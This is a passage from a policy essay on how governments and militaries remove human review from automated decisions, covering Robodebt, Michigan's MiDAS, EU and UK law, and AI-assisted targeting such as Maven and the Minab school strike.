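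The pressure is weaker than in lending because nobody can easily show that one forum decides better. An arbitration award has no later outcome to compare it with, and confidentiality keeps outsiders from comparing similar cases. Courts seldom correct mistakes because, although they can overturn an award for bias or misconduct, or because an arbitrator exceeded their powers, they generally cannot re-examine the reasoning. David Horton of the University of California, Davis, doubts that even an invented legal citation would be enough to overturn an award. Parties can compare prices and waiting times, so providers will compete on those.

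In consumer and employment disputes, the company usually chooses the forum, because it writes the arbitration clause and the customer or employee accepts it with the rest of the terms. Bloomberg Government reports that the association expects to extend its tool to these disputes. A company that chooses the forum would, like a health insurer, have reason to prefer software that tended to award customers less, and few customers could detect this.

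Users may also become more comfortable with machines. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) surveyed arbitration professionals and found significantly more trust in AI among those who used it regularly. People who already trust a tool are more likely to use it, so the survey does not show that experience creates trust. The association's president, Bridget McCormack, argues in its *MAICON 2025 Highlights* that restating each side's claims back to them can help people accept the outcome. That fits the experiments in which a hearing made an AI judge seem fairer, and restating the claims would work equally well without a human at the end of the process.

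Machine-only arbitration will most likely grow first in disputes that no human now decides. A supplier who is owed $5,000 will hesitate to pay $2,500 to claim it, but might pay $100 for a decision by software. Arbitrators would lose no cases to this, much as the automated eye test mostly reached patients who would not have seen a specialist. In larger disputes, the arbitrator's fee is small compared with the sum at stake, and the parties will keep paying it as long as a human signature makes the award safer to enforce. If an American appeals court upheld a machine-only award between two willing companies, parties would have much less reason to pay for the signature, and arbitrators who mainly approve drafts would have to show that their review changes something. Such a ruling would not affect bail judges, since a defendant still could not choose a cheaper court.

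## Welfare debts in Australia: human checks removed without any competitor

Criminal courts have kept their judges partly because a defendant cannot take a case to a cheaper court. Welfare agencies have no competitors either, but in Australia that did not protect the staff who checked benefit payments. From 2015 to 2019 the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients under a largely automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. A court case ended the scheme, and a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later investigated it.

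### What compliance officers used to do

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year. The department compared the two records by computer, and a mismatch could mean that it had paid someone too much.

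A compliance officer then opened the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the mismatch, the officer required more detailed pay records from the employer before the department could claim a debt. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the most likely overpayments, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

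Most mismatches never reached an officer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes a November 2014 email in which an official said that 260,000 people had mismatches for one year and that the department had staff to review about 30,000. The department also had 866,857 unexamined mismatches from three earlier years. At 30,000 a year, officers would have needed about 29 years to clear that backlog.

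In July 2015 the department began to treat the tax office's figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it. Staff ran the process by hand at first. The department put it online in July 2016, and from September it sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. Recipients had to log in and explain the mismatch. If they confirmed the annual figure or did not reply, the software could calculate a debt and add a 10% penalty. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

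The department had therefore stopped having officers read the file, talk to the recipient or contact the employer. Australian social security law lets computer programs make decisions, so these checks were largely voluntary. But the law required the department to base a debt on what the person had earned in each fortnight, and without the checks it often had no evidence of those earnings.

### A year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

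The software calculated debts without AI. It divided the income reported by the employer evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole financial year, and compared the result with what the recipient had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$20,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. If the employer gave the tax office only an annual figure, the software divides A$20,000 by the 26 fortnights in a year and gets A$769. It compares this with the zero the person reported and finds an apparent overpayment. Under the income test for the main unemployment benefit in late 2016, a fortnightly income of A$769 reduced a single person's payment by about A$384. Over 13 fortnights, that produces a debt of about A$5,000 and a penalty of about A$500.

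Before 2015, officers occasionally used averaging, usually with the recipient's agreement. It gives the right answer for a person who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation that averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

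The department knew how unreliable averaging was before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Another internal document, cited by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, recorded that averaging increased debts by 13%. Some averaged debts were too low and partly offset those that were too high, so an official who looked only at the total would have seen a moderate overestimate and missed that almost every debt in the sample was wrong.

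The overestimate also favoured the department. Like an insurer that wrongly denies a claim, the department kept the money unless the other person proved it wrong. In the inequality c + a > l + h, its accounts could show a gain in a even though its decisions had become less accurate.

### The warnings

In November 2014 a policy adviser at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone could defend debts calculated that way in court. The department's lawyers reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in December. Two department officials later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found the proposal laughable, or bad enough to make them want to swear, but they had not said so to Human Services.

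Ministers received a warning in February 2015 that the law would have to change. By March, the Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no new law was needed. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

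In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Some of them had moved house since they last claimed a benefit. This low response was a further warning, because under the scheme the department would average the income of anyone who did not reply. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

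Some of the remaining staff saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the new process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, but the Royal Commission found that the head did not engage with her concerns.

Keeping people in the process was not enough to prevent the errors. An officer who applies the same formula as the software, without asking the employer for payslips, will produce the same false debt. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts the manual programme of 2015 as part of Robodebt, and that staff-run programme had already greatly increased the use of averaging. In early 2017 the minister restored a manual step before the software could calculate an averaged debt. The department also suspended averaging for many unfinished cases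 until August, then resumed it.

### Which pressure replaced competition?

The backlog of unexamined mismatches gave officials a reason to automate, but they had been able to leave it alone for years. It did not inconvenience anyone, whereas a shortage of radiologists keeps a hospital's patients waiting. Clearing the backlog became urgent once officials estimated how much money the mismatches might bring in.

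The 2015 budget included measures that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. It forecast $1.1 billion from the 866,857 old mismatches alone, or about $1,270 each. The Royal Commission thought this unrealistic, partly because officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years and had probably recovered most of the money. But after Cabinet approved the measure, the government's budget depended on the savings. The commission described public service officials under pressure who felt they had to "just get it done".

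Ministers also expected political credit. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The commission heard evidence that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule. Political reward probably best explains why the scheme survived early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many false debts. Ministers had presented the scheme as a defence of taxpayers, and ending it would have meant admitting that it was taking money from people who owed nothing.

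The budget target was the closest thing to competitive pressure. It gave managers a figure to meet and made careful review look like an obstacle. But competition also penalises a lender whose software misjudges borrowers, whereas a government can count a saving as soon as it approves the forecast, and no other organisation gains if the forecast is wrong. Budget pressure can therefore lead a government to remove human reviewers even when the machine makes worse decisions than they do, as happened here. Robodebt is weak evidence about what governments will do once AI outperforms their staff, but it shows that they may remove human review before then.

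Automation also saved less labour than hoped. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions, and from 2018 it hired more through outside companies.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, a figure that appears to include debts cancelled before anyone had paid them. Refunds, compensation and the costs of the latest settlement come to about $1.4 billion in cash. Nearly all of this fell due after the five years of savings counted in the budget, and a later government agreed to pay the largest compensation award. The legal cost, l, was very large, but it hardly affected the people who decided to remove the reviewers.

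### Complaints without an exit

The department stopped raising debts from averaging alone on 19 November 2019.

| Evidence against averaging | Date | Time until the department stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Policy adviser calls it inconsistent with the law | November 2014 | 5 years |
| Media report many false debts | December 2016 | 2 years 11 months |
| Tribunal rules that averaging is not enough to establish a debt | March 2017 | 2 years 8 months |
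| Outside lawyers' draft advice says it is not permissible | August 2018 | 1 year 3 months |

Car lenders need about two years to see whether their loans have gone bad. The department got feedback much sooner, with clear evidence within three months of sending letters in bulk. People who had that evidence and the power to act on it then chose for a long time not to act.

Recipients could complain, but they had no other agency to turn to. Some had stopped claiming benefits, but the department could still take the money from their tax refunds. A 2016 law also allowed it to stop some debtors from leaving the country, and in June 2018 a minister approved a proposal to use that power against people with Robodebt debts.

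Complaints led the department to correct individual debts but not to end its practice of averaging incomes. When a tribunal member rejected an averaged debt, the department recalculated that person's debt and continued to average other people's incomes. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. In early 2019 the department responded to a Federal Court challenge by recalculating the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case. Most people never reached a tribunal or court. The law lecturer Darren O'Donovan told The New Daily (2019) that people had paid more than 150,000 debts without any review.

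Another case, brought by Deanna Amato, forced a change. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, had warned in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government settled, and the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid. In 2020 the government announced refunds, which came to $746 million for about 381,000 people. The debts it refunded or cancelled totalled $1.751 billion. A minister's count of 433,000 victims, reported by The New Daily (2023), is higher, presumably because it includes people who had not yet paid anything.

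Compensation took much longer. The first settlement of a class action paid about $112 million in 2022. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced a further $475 million in September 2025 (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*), and the Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will share it (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), or about $3,800 each on average. People who chose a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), nearly 12 years after the online system opened.

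Refunding the money only partly reverses the harm of a wrong debt. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them, and by July 2017 the minister knew that at least two families considered the scheme a factor in the deaths. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

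### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, could accuse a person of fraud and decide the case without any employee's involvement. In some cases it also divided a worker's pay for a quarter evenly among all the weeks, including any in which the person might not have worked. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefit.

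The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 found that 85% of about 40,000 automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an employee had played some part. Staff may have handled clearer cases, so the comparison does not measure exactly how much they helped. But 44% of the findings were wrong even with an employee involved, so a rule that only requires human involvement offers little protection. Michigan ended fully automated findings in less than two years but did not agree to a $20 million settlement until 2022.

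### Where the law requires a person

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A national parliament can therefore allow its welfare agency to decide claims entirely by computer. Where Article 22 applies, an organisation may not be able to avoid it by having a person sign off on the computer's decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

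The European Commission proposed in November 2025 rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The new wording would also make clear that a company can automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Agencies will have to assign trained people with the authority to oversee these systems, but those people need not approve each decision. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Until then, an agency's human oversight of its AI is voluntary unless Article 22 of the GDPR or a national law requires it. The Act would probably not cover Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

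Britain has moved furthest towards making review voluntary. Its old rule resembled Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. They must tell the person about the decision, let them contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health records, so disability benefits will be harder to automate than a payment that depends only on income. The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of its main working-age benefit, and staff decide the flagged cases. The new rules give the department more freedom to remove staff from those decisions.

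A right to request human review helps only the people who use it. In Australia's pilot, six in ten recipients did not answer the department's letter.

Australia has been slow to legislate on automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for them, with a clear route to review, published rules that independent experts could check, and a body to monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations at least in principle in November 2023, according to Services Australia, but was still consulting on the framework in January 2025. From 10 December 2026, a separate amendment to privacy law requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decision they make with the help of computer programs, but it does not require them to have a person review those decisions.

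### Australia after Robodebt

Australia made part of the same mistake in another system. Since 2018, software that applies fixed rules, not AI, has suspended or cancelled the payments of jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. A law change in 2022 gave officials discretion over some cancellations, but the employment department did not update the software, which kept cancelling payments without anyone considering individual circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that the department paused one type of cancellation in September 2024 and told the Ombudsman two months later that others might have been unlawful.

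An independent review, published by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, traced most of the system's problems to its original design in 2018, when Robodebt was still running. InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that the review compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. None of them relied on automation as heavily as Australia, and all involved people much more in decisions about penalties. Their welfare agencies have no competitors either, so agencies without competitors can keep human reviewers or remove them. How much human review remains seems to depend on what a government asks its agencies to achieve.

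Australia's disability insurance scheme, which funds support for more than 700,000 people, may soon give its staff less say over budgets. The Guardian reported in late 2025 that the scheme's agency was using machine learning to help draft support plans, with staff making the final decision. In December it reported a plan for a computer program to generate each person's budget from a standard assessment. Staff would largely lose the power to change that budget, and the appeals tribunal could order a new assessment but not set a different budget. The government says the new process will be fairer and more consistent, which is possible, since budgets now vary with the official who writes them. But the government also has a target for slowing the growth of the scheme's spending, so the agency will be under pressure to prefer a formula that produces lower budgets.

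Better AI could make such systems much fairer. An AI agent could now ask an employer for payslips, read them and calculate the correct income for each fortnight, at a small fraction of the cost of an officer's time. The department could have used such a tool to examine all 866,857 mismatches properly. It would then have found that many of the people owed little or nothing, and would have reported savings well below the budgeted figure.

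## Military targeting: rivalry between states and human approval of strikes

Armed forces, like welfare agencies, have no customers who can leave, but they do have rivals. A government that requires a person to approve every strike has to consider what an enemy without that requirement could do. Kulveit and colleagues apply their claim about competition to states as well as firms, and war seems to be the strongest case for it. Much of the human review is also voluntary. The laws of war require commanders to take precautions against killing civilians, but no American statute requires a person to approve each strike.

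### From detection to strike

American officers call the sequence of steps in a strike the *kill chain*. A sensor finds something that may be a target. Analysts identify it, fix its position and track it if it moves. Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it might kill, and lawyers advise on whether the strike would be legal. A commander approves it, a crew carries it out, and analysts then assess what it hit. Staff can do most of this weeks in advance for a barracks or a bridge, but a missile launcher may drive away within ten minutes, so they have to complete every step up to the strike in that time.

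A person in the loop must approve each strike before the weapon fires. A person on the loop supervises a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, which helps only if there is time to notice a mistake and stop it. Other weapons need no human involvement once they are switched on. The naval mine is an old example, and Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it, is a more selective one.

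All three arrangements concern the last steps of the chain. Software that finds and ranks targets can shape nearly everything an approving officer sees, so an army can automate most of the work and still truthfully say that a person approves every strike.

### A rivalry with little feedback

A lender that loses business to a faster competitor finds out within months and can copy the competitor's methods. Armies get much less information. In peacetime they learn from exercises based on their own assumptions about the enemy. In war the feedback is severe, but often too confused to show which method worked.

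After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army said that its Patriot missile-defence system had stopped 80% of the Iraqi missiles it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel, then lowered both figures. Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. If an army can't easily tell whether it hit its target, it will struggle even more to tell whether its human reviewers prevented civilian deaths.

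An army also cannot undo a mistaken strike, and a state that loses a war may not get a second chance. Fear of defeat pushes governments to adopt fast systems before anyone has shown that they work, although fear of a disastrous malfunction pushes the other way. In the inequality c + a > l + h, the saving c is mostly time, and a government that expects to fight for its survival may value that time very highly without having measured the saving. Secrecy adds to the pressure because neither side can see how much review the other still does, so each may be rushing to match a level of automation that the other has not reached.

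### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known account of rapid human approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. A sample check had found that it was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although a wrong approval could kill a family. That is longer than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a denial.

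Reviewing each of 37,000 names for half an hour would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 18 reviewers on duty around the clock for six weeks. The army had just called up some 300,000 reservists. The officers also said that commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. If their account is right, the reviews were short because commanders thought these targets deserved little care, rather than because the army lacked people.

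The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm it met the army's rules and international law. In both accounts, a person checked each target before a strike, but the accounts differ on what that check involved.

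### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the American company Palantir. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, says American forces alone struck that many. Within 38 days, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets.

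Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can list targets by type, rank them by importance, and suggest which unit should attack each one and with what weapon (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Maven has also used Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

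Some of the gains from speed protect people. Brennan cites an American general's estimate that AI cut the time needed to send threat warnings to pilots from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

On the first morning of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A United Nations mission counted 157, and Iranian state media gave a higher figure.

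The school building had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. According to Air Force Times, satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the site as part of the compound.

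What else went wrong is known mostly from leaks:

- **Ignored warnings.** Officials told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. They did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were part of the software used to develop targets.
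- **Trust in the software.** Maven included the site among those it recommended for the first day, and some staff relied on its recommendations too much. This comes from Bloomberg's investigation, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- **Missing specialists.** Bloomberg also reported that the military's experts on civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that reduced their role.
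- **Lost knowledge.** One analyst had apparently identified the building as a school before the strike, according to Iron Mountain Daily News (2026).

In March, officials had blamed human error and said new technology was an unlikely cause. The later reports don't necessarily contradict them. People let a record go out of date, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and people approved that recommendation. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, which may be true of the code if Maven only repeated what the database contained. But a ranked list on a commander's screen looks more authoritative than an old database entry with a warning attached. By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

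David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on the strike at Minab, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. Human approval was therefore probably in place, and it did not prevent the strike.

### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon has published totals of targets struck, and its regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has publicly praised the AI tools, but it has said very little about Minab. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report that in May Cooper called the inquiry "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise-missile base. That account of the school's location is hard to reconcile with the wall in the satellite images. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated"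 with an American attack.

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. Cohen reports that the first two were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. The third, in which analysts re-examine all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. One official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Other sources said that the two could have run at the same time, and that almost nobody was allowed to see what the investigators had learned. The investigating officer submitted a report in April. In October Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, and it was still unpublished on 26 November.

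The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

Outsiders could better judge whether human review of Maven's recommendations is a formality if the Pentagon also disclosed how often officers reject them and the error rate in a sample of past strikes.

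Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff must also update planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. These changes would probably have helped at Minab, where an internet search might have been enough to catch the error. But Maven still cannot correct the underlying database, and commanders who ignored one kind of warning in a hurry could ignore another. A rule that blocked a strike until a named officer had answered the warning would be harder to get around.

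### Eighty-six seconds or half an hour

At 1,000 targets a day, forces strike one target every 86 seconds on average. Human review may still be possible at that rate, because reviewers can work in parallel and can begin reviewing targets before the war starts.

| Review per target | Total for 1,000 targets | Desks needed if done in one day | Desks needed if spread over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
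| 86 seconds | 24 hours | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 | fewer than 1 |
| 8 hours | 8,000 hours | 333 | 11 |

The table assumes desks staffed around the clock, each of which requires four or five people working normal weeks. Spending thirty minutes on each target would therefore require about 100 people, even if they did all the work on the first day. Over the 38 days, at an average of about 340 targets a day, the same time per target would require only seven desks.

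Time was a constraint for some targets. Iran's leaders and mobile launchers would have scattered after the first explosions, so attacking many places at once had military value. But the walled compound was a fixed target, and the school had been separate from it for about a decade, so staff could have checked the site in January.

Staffing explains a little more. Thirty minutes of review helps only if the reviewer can find new information. A reviewer who spent that time with the same outdated record would have approved the same strike, much as an Australian official using the same averaging formula produced the same false debt. Cuts had left too few specialists who knew how to look for signs of civilian life, but the Pentagon had chosen to make those cuts, and according to CNN, the commanders had warnings and set them aside. Doctrine, meaning what commanders were told to value and what they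 could skip, was therefore the main limit on review at Minab. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

Competition explains little of this. Iran had no comparable targeting system, so American forces did not risk losing to a faster one. They hurried because their own plan called for a fast opening. That pressure was closer to the Australian budget target than to a rival lender's lower price.

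An army could learn how much review helps by checking the results of its strikes. Suppose 1% of strikes hit the wrong building and better review would halve that. By the sample-size formula, detecting the difference would take about 4,700 strikes in each group, fewer than American forces carried out in Iran in three weeks. No commander would randomly assign strikes to weaker review, but even a careful audit of past strikes requires somebody to examine where the missiles landed. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, considers the lack of such checks a bigger risk than whether a person or a machine decides.

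Evidence from earlier wars is limited. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early American use of military AI in Somalia and finds no sign that it reduced civilian harm, which rose when the technology arrived. But the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the rise may have had little to do with AI.

### Where a person is too slow

In some kinds of combat, physics limits the time a person has to approve a shot. A ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon, about 28 km away for an antenna 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second then takes about 90 seconds to arrive, and a supersonic one at 800 metres a second takes about 35. As a last defence, American ships carry the Phalanx gun, which can detect, track and fire at a target without waiting for an order. In January 2024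 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used it against a missile from Yemen's Houthi movement that had come within about a mile, roughly five seconds' flight at the slower speed.

Crews of such systems can switch the automatic mode on and off, but they can't review individual shots. Few people object, because the targets are mostly incoming weapons and a crew that waits may die. Success rates can also be high. Israel's army says its Iron Dome system stops about 90% of the rockets it tries to intercept, but the Patriot's record is a reason to be cautious about figures from armies that use these weapons.

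Automatic defences can make mistakes. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon panel later found that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust it. Its designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq was firing only a few missiles, so the crews often had room to be more suspicious. Keeping a person in charge doesn't always prevent such mistakes either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, believing that it was diving towards them, while the ship's system correctly showed it climbing.

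In Ukraine the usual obstacle is jamming. Pilots steer small attack drones by video link, and Russian jammers often break the link as a drone gets close to its target. So Ukrainian manufacturers added *terminal guidance*. The pilot picks out a vehicle on screen, and software follows its image for the last few hundred metres, even with no signal. At 100 km an hour, the final 500 metres take 18 seconds, during which the pilot may be unable to call off the attack.

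Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised hit rates from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7, so each hit would cost 60% less even if guidance doubled the price of a drone. The figures come from people close to the programmes, and hit rates probably vary with weather, jamming and pilots' skill, but most armies would still want the technology if the gain were half as large.

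The drone war in Ukraine resembles a financial market more closely than anything in the Iran war does. Thousands of similar attacks give quick feedback, units share videos of what worked, and both sides copy each other within months. Yet pilots have first given up control over the last seconds of an attack, and they still choose the target. Both armies also use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can stay in control to the end. The cable limits range and can snag, but its use shows that jamming doesn't make autonomy inevitable.

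The next step would be a drone that looks for another target after losing its first. Nobody would then have judged whether the second target was an ambulance. A Ukrainian drone developer thought the Minab strike also showed the danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can be about when and where to switch a weapon on, so the directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

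The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts several kinds, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, so a Ukrainian-style drone with terminal guidance would normally qualify. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

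The 2023 version of the directive on autonomous weapons was still in force when the war on Iran began. A defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, though since 2023 the law has required the department to notify Congress within 30 days. Maven does not fire weapons, and people approve the strikes it suggests, so a stricter directive might not have affected Minab. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, points instead to the lack of any rule forcing the Pentagon, which made Maven a permanent programme in March, to pause and order an independent audit after a strike that kills many civilians.

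### A supplier says no

Companies can also limit how the military uses their models. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement but would not let a supplier dictate how it fought. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough for them. On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

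Anthropic challenged its exclusion in court. In May, Klare wrote that the company was barred from serving the military and that OpenAI and others had been brought in to replace it. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the government has told a court that xAI's Grok helped to enable strikes on Iran. OpenAI's published terms forbid using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, so the limit depends largely on the Pentagon's own directive.

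The kind of competition found in finance also existed in military targeting, but among suppliers. A company that insists on human control can lose the contract to one that insists on less, so a single company's refusal delays the military only while the military has no good substitute. Anthropic also objected only to weapons that operate without a person involved. It had already allowed Claude to be used in Maven, where a person approved the strikes.

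### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft agreement by 2028. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, reports that 98 states supported such an instrument by the midpoint of the convention's review conference in November.

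The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relying on the Guardian, reports that an all-night session ended before dawn on 21 November without overcoming Russian objections. Members agreed only to work out an instrument, again by consensus, that may contain no legal obligations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the result and again called for binding rules.

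A treaty could weaken the pressure of rivalry, because a state would have less reason to fear falling behind if its opponents accepted the same limits. But compliance would be hard to verify, because the same drone can wait for a pilot's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. An inspector can count missiles far more easily than check which software a weapon will run in a war.

### Why commanders might keep control

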